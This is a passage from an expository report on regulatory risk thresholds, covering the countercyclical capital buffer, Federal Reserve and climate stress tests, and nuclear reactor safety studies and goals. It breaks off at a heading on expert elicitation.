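Döme and Sigmund tested whether authorities in the EU, Norway and Iceland followed the Basel formula between 2015 and 2023. They compared the buffer rates authorities announced with those the formula had given two or four quarters earlier. If authorities had followed the formula, a rate one percentage point higher under it would have raised the actual rate by about one point. The estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Other indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends, such as measures of house prices, did not influence the decisions either.

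Countries with a positive neutral policy set rates 1.02 percentage points higher than countries without one. In a model with no other variables, this policy and the formula together explained 44% of the variation in rates.

That finding is partly true by definition, since a country that promises a buffer in normal times will usually have one. Döme and Sigmund's classification of countries may also exaggerate the effect. They counted Sweden and the Czech Republic as having the policy throughout, but the Czech central bank introduced it in 2019 and Sweden in 2021. Sweden had raised its buffer to 2.5% before then. The formula also gave zero in at least three quarters of the observations, so there were few chances to see whether authorities would act on a positive signal.

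Buffers were also about 0.4 points higher in countries where banks do not help pay for their own supervision. This could mean that banks influence the supervisors they fund, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. The effect was stronger where government alone funds supervision, but that result comes from a single country, Sweden.

The formula looks better in their reconstruction of the years before 2008. They calculated the buffer it would have required in each EU country and multiplied it by an estimate of banks' risk-weighted assets. By the end of 2006, the extra capital would have totaled about €287 billion, compared with about €240 billion that governments spent supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. They conclude that the formula would have produced enough capital to cover the support.

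The €287 billion is an upper bound. It assumes banks would have added the full buffer to the capital they already held, and that the requirement would not have slowed their lending. It also counts each buffer from the day of the decision, although banks would have had up to a year to comply. A more serious problem is that the EU-wide total doesn't show which countries' banks would have held the capital. Spanish banks' capital could not have covered German banks' losses, and the formula would have required no buffer for lending in Germany.

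### Costs and objections

Banks may respond to a higher capital requirement by lending less. Latvia's central bank estimated that raising requirements by one percentage point over a year would reduce lending by 2.7% after two years. In a Lithuanian model, a one-point increase permanently reduced GDP by 0.1%. Supporters reply that these effects are smaller if regulators raise the buffer gradually while banks are profitable, since banks can then use retained earnings instead of cutting loans. The ECB's simulations support this.

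The benefits are harder to estimate because they depend on how likely a shock is, and the ECB's simulation assumes that one occurs. The Banque de France instead estimated the shocks that had occurred. It found that a 1% neutral rate would have made only a minor difference from 2021 to 2023, and the direction of that difference was unclear. Because the period was short and had no banking crisis, this is better evidence that the default does little harm in ordinary times than that it would help in bad ones.

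Another objection is that the neutral rate duplicates existing requirements, above all the systemic risk buffer, an EU tool for dangers that no other capital requirement covers. About 70% of the European countries without a neutral rate see an overlap with other requirements, against about 25% of those with one. Italy chose the systemic risk buffer. The Banca d'Italia argues that this buffer is meant for dangers such as shocks unrelated to the credit cycle, and that EU law would need clarifying before authorities used the countercyclical buffer for them. The systemic risk buffer also does not normally require twelve months' notice.

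Estonia and the Netherlands made the opposite choice: both released a systemic risk buffer during the pandemic and later replaced it with a neutral countercyclical buffer rate, so that banks would not face both requirements. They argue that the countercyclical buffer is better understood abroad. Other EU countries must also apply it, up to a rate of 2.5%, to their own banks' lending in the country that sets it, whereas recognizing a systemic risk buffer is voluntary. Italy's buffer is also meant to be in place before an unexpected shock, so the disagreement is mostly about which legal instrument to use for the default rate.

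Countries with a high neutral rate have less room to raise it before reaching the 2.5% limit, above which other countries may decline to apply the increase to their own banks. A regulator starting at 2% can add only half a percentage point in a boom before reaching that limit. Latvia chose 1% partly to leave more room. By January 2025, no country in the European Economic Area had gone above 2.5%.

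Banks may also hold on to the capital and restrict lending after the regulator releases the buffer, if they expect to have to rebuild it soon. Denmark cut its buffer to zero in March 2020, promising no increase before 2021, but later raised it to 2.5% in three quarters, between September 2022 and March 2023. Poland has said it will normally wait at least two years after a release before restoring its neutral rate. Most countries built up their neutral rate only after the pandemic, so there is still little evidence of how banks behave when a regulator releases it.

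## Bank stress tests: scenarios from past recessions and scenarios for climate losses

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a specified bad scenario. Several European central banks used such tests to size their default buffers, and in the United States the results set part of each large bank's capital requirement. Regulators can run the test without any warning of a recession, because they assume one. They must still choose how severe to make it, and that choice affects how much capital banks must hold, much as the levels 2 and 10 do under the Basel formula.

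### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A scenario consists of paths for economic variables over about three years. *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives paths for 28 variables, including unemployment, house prices and interest rates, up to the first quarter of 2029. Banks report their loans, securities and finances to the Federal Reserve, which runs these data and the scenario through its own models. The models estimate each bank's income and losses, then use these to estimate its capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets.

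The Federal Reserve then turns the fall in that ratio into a requirement, the stress capital buffer:

Stress capital buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + one year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

The buffer is at least 2.5% and is added to the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank. For example, a hypothetical bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of capital has a capital ratio of 12%. In the scenario it earns $15 billion and loses $31 billion, which leaves $44 billion of capital and lowers the ratio by 3.2 percentage points to 8.8%. If the bank plans to pay $2 billion in dividends, or 0.4% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.2% plus 0.4%, or 3.6%. Its total requirement is then 8.1%, before any surcharge for very large banks.

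In the 2026 test, 32 banks would together have lost nearly $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans. Their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. A bank whose ratio fell by the same 1.6 points would get the 2.5% minimum unless its dividends exceeded 0.9% of risk-weighted assets. A somewhat harsher scenario would not change the requirement for such a bank.

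### A recession made from past recessions

The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) contains the rule for the "severely adverse" scenario, which is used to set capital. Unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10%, the Federal Reserve will usually raise the peak to 10%. It starts with unemployment because it considers this the most representative single measure of a bad economy, then sets most other variables to match.

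The numbers come from a table of nine US recessions since 1957, four of which the Federal Reserve classes as severe:

| Severe recession | Length (quarters) | Fall in GDP (%) | Total rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1973–75 | 6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 1981–82 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 2007–09 | 7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Average | 6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The range of 3 to 5 points roughly covers the values in the last column, and 10% is the average peak in the three most recent of these recessions. Six to eight quarters is the average length of a severe recession plus the time unemployment usually keeps rising afterwards.

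The rule gives different results depending on where unemployment starts:

| Starting unemployment | After a rise of 3 to 5 points | Peak under the rule | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6.5–8.5% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 4.5% | 7.5–9.5% | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 6% | 9–11% | 10–11% | 4–5 points |
| 8% | 11–13% | 11–13% | 3–5 points |

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises 5.5 points in seven quarters, from 4.5% in the last quarter of 2025 to 10% in the third quarter of 2027. Whenever unemployment starts below 5%, the 10% floor alone determines the peak.

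A rule based on past recessions produced a larger rise in unemployment than any recession in the table. The 10% figure comes from three recessions that began with average unemployment of nearly 6%, and the rule applies their peak to an economy that starts with lower unemployment. The Federal Reserve wanted this effect because risks build up in good times, when they are hard to see. It also wanted to avoid a test that became harsher in a slump, which would push banks to cut lending when borrowers most needed it. It rejected a fixed peak with no minimum rise because a test that began when unemployment was already high might then include hardly any stress.

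Even so, in the first recession after the 2019 statement, US unemployment rose far outside the range, from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April. Banks withstood the recession, but government support for households and firms prevented many of the loan losses that such a rise would normally cause, so the episode is weak evidence on whether the test had been severe enough.

House prices have a separate rule because they do not reliably fall in recessions. The Federal Reserve divides a house price index by disposable income per person and lowers the ratio by 25%, or to its trough after the 2007–09 recession if that is lower. In the three housing slumps it relied on, the ratio fell by 15.9%, 17.0% and 41.3%, an average of 24.7%. As with Britain's influence on the Basel thresholds, one event largely determined the number, since the average would have been about 16% without the last slump.

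The Federal Reserve also considered using a forecasting model to choose a scenario with a set probability, such as 1% or 5%. It decided against this partly because the estimated probability depends on the model, and partly because people think about recessions in terms of how high unemployment goes. The scenario therefore has no stated probability.

### Adding risks that are not in the record

The 2019 statement allows scenarios to include "salient risks" that past recessions would not suggest. Under the statement, the Federal Reserve will lean towards including risks of uncertain importance during long expansions. Earlier scenarios had included an oil price shock, a severe recession in the euro area and a sharp slowdown in China. One commenter wanted the Federal Reserve to go further by considering a war with North Korea or the collapse of the Bitcoin market.

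Each year Federal Reserve staff consult two other US bank regulators, identify the risks that look unusually high, and adjust only the variables those risks affect. This makes the test less dependent on the past, but someone has to think of each risk first, and its size is often still based on past events. For sudden shocks to market prices, the Federal Reserve expects that similar historical events will probably guide the severity of the hypothetical ones.

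These market shocks apply to banks with large trading operations. For the 2012 and 2013 tests, the Federal Reserve specified more than 35,000 price and rate movements, mostly taken from the second half of 2008, and assumed that six months of changes happened at once. By 2011, only three years later, the extra interest that investors demanded on the debt of some euro-area governments and financial firms had passed its 2008 levels, so the 2008 data were no longer an adequate guide to those prices and the Federal Reserve had to add newer figures.

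### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios for comment. It received five comments, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The following month, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it proposed to open the models themselves to public comment and to amend its policy statement on scenarios. The amended statement would add numerical guides for many variables whose paths previously depended more on judgement.

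The 2026 scenario follows the proposed guides, although the Federal Reserve had not adopted them. Where a guide gives a range, as for stock market volatility, the Federal Reserve generally chose values in or near the most severe third, because share prices had risen 41% in two years and it wants harsher tests in good times. In the scenario, share prices fall by about 58%, house prices by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

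Publishing the method does not settle how severe the scenario should be. Unemployment peaks at 10% in both of the Federal Reserve's last two tests, but GDP falls by 7.8% in the 2025 scenario and by only 4.6% in the 2026 one (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve took the 2026 GDP path from a newly published model of the economy, whereas in earlier years it had used expert judgement to adjust the output of a similar model. The 4.6% fall is closer to those in the table of past recessions.

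Supporters of disclosure argue that banks and the public should be able to check rules that affect billions of dollars of capital. But a bank that knows the models and the shocks can rearrange its assets to do well in the test without becoming safer. In 2019 the Federal Reserve said one advantage of varying the market shocks was that firms would find this harder to do.

The 2026 stress test results will not change any bank's capital requirement. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the existing stress capital buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that reflect public comments. In June it was still reviewing those comments.

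Neither the summary of the 2026 US scenario nor its list of variables mentions AI. The recession begins with an abrupt fall in investors' appetite for risk, which would presumably lower the share prices of AI companies along with others. The Bank of England's 2025 test of the largest British banks assumed a global supply shock. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms' conduct, to run stress tests specifically for AI. A scenario for a crash in AI shares would be easier to design because regulators can copy earlier market crashes. They have no earlier case to copy for many banks becoming unable to operate without the same AI supplier.

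### Tests that banks passed before they failed

Stress tests were common before 2008 but gave little warning of the financial crisis. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that such tests are poorly suited to finding weaknesses in calm times. Shortly before Iceland's three main banks collapsed in October 2008, the International Monetary Fund had reported that stress tests suggested the country's banking system was resilient.

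Stress tests based on recent data can understate losses. During a boom, borrowers repay, asset prices rise and banks look well capitalised, so a model fitted to those years predicts small losses just when risks are greatest. Models used in past stress tests also left out much of what makes a crisis severe, such as banks selling assets at the same time and driving down prices for each other. In such models a modest shock produces a modest loss, which officials may take as evidence that banks are safe.

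They are more positive about tests run during a crisis. By 2009 it was clear that conditions could become severe, and US authorities stress-tested 19 large banks and found that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. This success is of little help to a regulator who wants to act years before the first crisis.

The best-documented failure of a stress test involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test. In July 2008 it still described both as adequately capitalised, and in September the government had to take control of them. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the regulator's model and identified two causes. The regulator never updated the model's equations while the rule was in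 force, although mortgage lending changed greatly, and it assumed a much too mild fall in house prices.

The mild scenario and the outdated model would each have led the regulator to underestimate losses on its own. A harsher scenario alone would not have been enough, because the model's estimate of how falling house prices lead to defaults was based on an earlier generation of loans. Any indicator of dependence on AI would have the same problem if AI systems changed faster than the model it relied on.

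The bank failures of March 2023 exposed a different gap. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by 4.5 percentage points between March 2022 and February 2023. On 9 March, customers who had noticed the losses withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

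Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that it was not due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. But the test would probably not have exposed the bank's risk of losses on bonds, because interest rates stayed near zero in the 2022 scenario and fell sharply in the 2023 one. Rates were low in both because the scenarios were modeled on recessions, in which central banks usually cut rates. Falling rates raise the value of bonds, so the 2023 scenario would have shown a gain on the assets that caused the bank to fail.

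The historical record contained a precedent for the rate shock. The 2019 statement lists the stagflation of 1974 and the inflation of 1977–79 as possible models for a second, milder scenario, which the Federal Reserve later dropped. Commenters had also asked for a test of banks' funding, and one had proposed simulating a run on a set percentage of that funding. The Federal Reserve agreed that its test omitted an important risk, reliance on money that can leave quickly, although it was considering short-term borrowing from financial markets and the run on Silicon Valley Bank came mostly from uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve postponed adding a funding test so that it could study the issue further.

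In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran extra scenarios in which banks suddenly had to pay more for deposits, one of them with rising interest rates, but these did not affect capital requirements. The main scenario for 2026 again has risk-free rates falling. The Bank of England's 2025 test instead combined a recession with a rise in the Bank's own interest rate to 8%.

### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts by defining failure, such as its capital falling to the legal minimum, and searches for events that would cause it, rather than choosing a scenario and calculating the loss. It then considers which of these events are plausible and what it could do about them. Britain's Financial Services Authority, then the country's main financial regulator, made such tests compulsory for banks and large investment firms after the 2008 crisis.

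Suppose an invented bank has £6 billion of capital above its minimum. Every point added to unemployment costs it £0.8 billion in bad loans, and every point added to interest rates takes £1.5 billion off its bonds. A fall in rates brings an equal gain. In a standard recession scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 points and rates fall by 2, so the bank loses £4.4 billion on loans, gains £3 billion on bonds and passes easily. For a reverse test, it looks for all the combinations that use up its spare capital:

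0.8 × (rise in unemployment) + 1.5 × (rise in interest rates) = 6

One solution is a 4-point rise in interest rates without a recession. An official who had considered only recessions might not have thought of it, but the search finds it immediately. The bank would not have to recognise the whole loss in its accounts if it could hold the bonds until they matured. But depositors could force it to sell by withdrawing their money, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

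For its 2026 stress test, the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to start with a fall of at least 3 percentage points in their capital ratios and identify geopolitical events that could cause it. Each bank had to find events to which it was particularly exposed. This approach suits a risk whose effects differ widely between banks, but it makes their answers harder to compare.

A reverse test starts from a description of failure, so it needs no record of past crises and can be applied to dependence on AI as well as to banks. It relies less on someone imagining the right scenario, but it can only find causes that are included in its model of how failure happens. If the invented bank's equation contained only unemployment and interest rates, the search would not reveal that the failure of a computer supplier could also close the bank. The search also produces many combinations without probabilities,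 and managers who dislike a result can dismiss it as far-fetched.

### Climate scenarios

Central banks face a more basic problem with climate change, because no modern economy has gone through the amount of warming they want to test. They divide climate risk into physical risk, which is the damage from heat, floods and other effects of warming, and transition risk, which is the losses caused by a shift away from fossil fuels. A sudden carbon tax, for instance, could bankrupt a power company that still owes its bank money.

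Many climate stress tests use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group founded in 2017 that had 147 central banks and supervisors as members by December 2025. In its long-term scenarios, analysts start with assumptions about climate policy, calculate emissions and warming, and then estimate the effects on GDP and other variables. In "Net Zero 2050" governments cut emissions early, in "Delayed Transition" they act late and abruptly, and in "Current Policies" they keep only existing measures. A bank or supervisor then has to estimate which borrowers would default.

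The Bank of England and the European Central Bank used the second edition of the NGFS scenarios in their climate tests, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*. The Bank of England's exercise, launched in 2021, covered the largest British banks and insurers over thirty years. In one scenario, climate policy tightened from 2021. In another, it tightened suddenly from 2031 and caused a recession. The third assumed no new policy and 3.3°C of warming, and the Bank moved damage it would otherwise expect between 2050 and 2080 into the thirty-year period.

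The Bank's results, published in 2022, suggested that climate risks would reduce firms' annual profits by around 10–15% on average, which firms could probably absorb. The Bank had said from the start that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements. It wanted to learn about the risks and make firms examine their own exposures, and it found that some firms were able to do this much better than others.

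The European Central Bank's 2022 climate stress test covered 104 banks and required 41 of them to estimate losses. These banks estimated that they would lose about €70 billion in total from a disorderly three-year transition, a drought and a flood. The ECB warned that this figure greatly understated the danger because it covered only about a third of the banks' exposures and the scenarios did not include a general economic downturn. About 60% of the 104 banks had no framework for climate stress tests. Supervisors could consider the results in their overall assessment of a bank, but the results did not feed directly into its capital requirement.

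Recession and climate stress tests look similar but have very different consequences. If a bank objects to holding more capital, the regulator can defend the rise in unemployment assumed in a recession test by comparing it with nine earlier rises. Regulators had no comparable defence for the climate scenarios. The climate tests did help to reveal missing data and weak models, and a scenario can be informative enough for that without being accurate.

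### The retracted damage estimate

Economists estimate the income lost to warming with a damage function, an equation that relates changes in the climate to changes in output. They usually derive it from past data, by checking whether regional economies grew more slowly after unusually hot or wet years, and then apply it to the warming expected in future. So even these scenarios depend on a historical record, though it covers ordinary variation in weather and not the disaster in question.

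In November 2024 the network adopted a new damage function for the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios. The function came from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had published in *Nature* that April. It raised the estimated loss of global GDP in 2050, compared with a hypothetical world without climate risks, from 2% to 7% under Net Zero 2050 and from 5% to 15% under Current Policies (NGFS, 2024).

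The old function used only average temperature. The new one added variations in temperature and several measures of rain, but most of the increase came from the assumption about how long the damage would last. If a hot year cuts growth by 0.3 percentage points and growth then returns to normal, output ends up 0.3% lower. If growth is also 0.3 points lower in each of the next nine years, output ends up about 3% lower. The new function allowed for effects lasting up to ten years, so small differences in the estimated yearly effect could add up to a large difference in the total.

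The losses rose even though the network had switched some of its other assumptions from pessimistic values to median ones. It had used pessimistic values in earlier editions because it thought the old function was likely to understate the damage. The network also warned that the uncertainty was wide, and that the scenarios left out migration, long-term adaptation and tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly.

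*Nature* published two critiques of the paper in August 2025. In the first, critics noted that the paper's projected loss for 2100, 62% of global GDP, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates (Retraction Watch, 2025). They traced the gap to faulty economic data for Uzbekistan, and removing that country brought the result close to the earlier estimates. In the second, Christof Schötz argued that the paper had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. Regions in the same economic zone often boom and slump together, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred separate economies. After correcting for this, he found that the results were no longer statistically significant.

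Kotz and his colleagues accepted most of the criticism and revised their data and method. Their estimate of the income lost after 26 years fell only from 19% to 17%, but its uncertainty range widened. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the error and says the team will submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant regions.

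The network had already told users about the critiques and noted that the revision had a limited effect on the results. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to consider the retraction when interpreting the fifth edition, but left the affected figures available. The network's estimates of transition risk and of damage from extreme events were mostly unaffected, as were its separate short-term scenarios. It set up an independent scientific advisory committee and promised an updated method in the next edition, which is due at the end of 2026 and had not appeared by October.

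*A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (Pielke, 2025) criticised the network for not correcting the damage function at once. Pielke, a political scientist who often disputes estimates of climate damage, quotes an analysis with a stronger objection in *Too Big to Fail*. The analysis cites a study of 800 plausible damage functions, whose results ranged from large economic gains to large losses, and questions why the network relied on a single paper when there was so little agreement. The network could reply that it had chosen recent, peer-reviewed work and published its limitations, but neither step protected users from an error in one country's data. Showing results from several functions side by side would at least have let users see how much the results depended on one of them.

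Other researchers think the usual estimates are too low. Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) describes a survey of 68 climate scientists by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker. The survey's lead author objects that economic models assume the future will behave like the past, and so miss abrupt changes and disasters that set off other disasters. A separate report by Exeter researchers and British actuaries put the loss at 25% of projected GDP if warming reaches 2°C by 2050. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* makes the narrower point that a dispute over the size of the damage does not remove the threat. That is correct and a good reason to prepare for losses, but a supervisor cannot use it to decide how large a loss to test banks against.

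If supervisors had set capital in proportion to the GDP loss in the Current Policies scenario, the requirement would have tripled between the fourth and fifth editions without any comparable change in the climate. The main research supporting it would then have been retracted a year later. The retraction caused much less disruption than this would have, because the tests did not directly affect capital. The tests may not stay separate from capital requirements. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reported that an updated guide for supervisors in September 2026 included capital buffers among the possible responses to climate risk.

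Supervisors can avoid long-range estimates of climate damage by asking what would happen if investors suddenly began to expect the damage. The Bank of England (2026) estimates that a rapid repricing of bonds and shares to reflect climate risks could move markets about as much as recent episodes of stress did. The Bank can check the size of this shock against past events, but the result covers only the financial reaction and leaves out most of the physical harm.

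## Nuclear safety goals: accident rates estimated from component failures and expert judgment

Nuclear regulators wanted to estimate the probability of a disaster, whereas a bank stress test simply assumes one. The accident that concerned them was a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats until it liquefies and can release its radioactivity. No commercial reactor had yet had one. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a bad core melt could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the commission's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of this probability.

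For years afterwards, regulators licensed reactors under conservative engineering rules without calculating the risk that remained. In the 1970s, engineers began using the failure rates of reactor components to estimate how often accidents would happen.

### Building a rate out of smaller failures

The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a power cut, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces back to its possible causes. Nobody had a record of core melts, but industry had long records of failed pumps, valves and batteries.

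Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity once every ten years. Two diesel generators should then start and run the cooling pumps. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but it fails one time in ten.

The fault tree for a generator might contain a dead battery (0.4%), a blocked fuel line (0.3%) and a generator out of service for repair (0.3%). Any one of these is enough, so the probabilities add up to about 1%. For a core melt, though, both generators and the steam pump must fail, so along the event tree the probabilities multiply:

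Core melts per year = 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 1 in a million

Multiplying the two generator probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both at once, such as a flood or a mechanic making the same mistake on each. The chance of losing both is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108, instead of 0.0001.

| Number of generators | Core melts per year if failures are independent | If one failure in ten disables them all |
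|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 93,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

With two generators, the common cause makes a core melt almost eleven times as likely, and it removes nearly all the benefit of adding a third. Engineers have plenty of data on dead batteries but very little on events that disable everything together, so the estimate with the weakest evidence can have the largest effect on the result.

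### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full application to American reactors was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). The Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the final version in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people, who spent three years and $4 million on it. They used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems on those paths would fail, including through errors by operators and maintenance staff.

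The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 each year with 100 reactors running. Its summary gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way on accident probabilities, which for core melts would mean a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

Experience alone could not have supported such a low figure. Reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower than this bound, and only the trees and the numbers in them supported the difference.

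The team predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity for long enough. It calculated that someone living within 25 miles of a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The summary compared this with the risks from cars, fires and lightning but left it to society to decide what risk was acceptable.

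### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Complaints from Congress, especially about the summary, led the Commission to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

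The reviewers' most damaging example concerned failures with a common cause. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods into the core, and the study estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing was 1 in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred caused the other two to fail, the chance was 1 in a million. The study took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product, and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The study had no good reason to prefer one average to the other, and the reviewers wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind".

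Some of the study's errors overstated the risk. It gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, when a worker's candle started a cable fire that disabled much of the emergency equipment. But the reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk, and they pointed out that no analyst can prove a tree is complete. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate far below the limit set by experience.

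The nuclear industry agreed with the Lewis Committee that the study's estimate was much less certain than it had looked. But it argued that the estimate was too high, while the committee had not said whether it was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply based on earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow.

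In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Its chairman told Congress that the Commission no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission still wanted staff to use the method to compare designs or accident paths, since an error common to both sides of a comparison may cancel out.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. On the control panel, the valve appeared to have closed. Operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

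The accident combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error, all of which the Reactor Safety Study had identified as risks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. The Reactor Safety Study was also right that a core melt need not harm many people. In this accident, the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped.

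The accident was harder to reconcile with the estimated rate. The reviewers put American and foreign experience with this type of reactor at 659 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 3%. This casts some doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it, since one event in 659 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 120.

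### How much risk is acceptable

After Three Mile Island, official inquiries told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to state how safe reactors had to be. In 1986 it adopted two qualitative goals: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Commission's 2025 history, describes the two numerical limits it used to define "significant". For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

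Accidents killed about 6 in 10,000 Americans each year, according to the Reactor Safety Study, and 0.1% of that is 6 in 10 million. The Commission argued that an added risk this small would give people living near a plant no special reason for concern. It did not claim that a slightly larger risk would be significant, and many industry commenters had preferred 1%.

The 0.1% figure expresses how much risk the Commission thought it fair to impose. It could not have been derived from accident data, and it would make as much sense if reactors had never failed or failed often. Other proposals from the same years show that people could disagree widely about the limit. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested limiting a neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, and Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000. These limits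 did not all cover the same deaths, but the gap is mainly a difference about values that better data on component failures would not have closed.

It is hard to determine whether a given plant meets the limit, because the answer depends on the wind, the speed of evacuation and how the containment fails. The Commission therefore wanted a benchmark closer to what engineers could calculate. In 1982 it proposed a maximum core-melt rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It left this rate out of the final policy in 1986, but endorsed it in June 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". Its advisory committee suggested also limiting the chance that the containment would fail after core damage to one in ten.

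The two levels fit together as follows:

Risk of prompt death = (core damage rate) × (chance the containment fails) × (chance a neighbour then dies)

At the benchmark values, the first two terms come to 1 in 100,000. The plant stays within 6 in 10 million if an average neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is below 6%.

Unlike the 0.1%, the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 reflects both value judgments and limits on what can be shown in practice. The advisory committee, which had proposed the same figure as a goal in 1980, doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a plant was much safer than this, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum supported the figure because it wanted accidents like Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be in operation. A regulator could accept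 either argument without the other, and a larger number of reactors would weaken only the second.

A benchmark that looks cautious can be badly matched to the goal it is meant to serve. The 1986 policy suggested a third number, that large releases of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Staff spent several years trying to define "large" and found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits. The Commission abandoned the attempt in 1993.

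A plant does not have to close if it crosses these levels. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards and said the goals should be used to assess its regulations as a whole. The goals also help decide when existing plants must add equipment beyond the legal minimum. A change that lowers the core damage rate by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as a substantial improvement, and staff then weigh it against its cost.

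### Asking experts for the missing numbers

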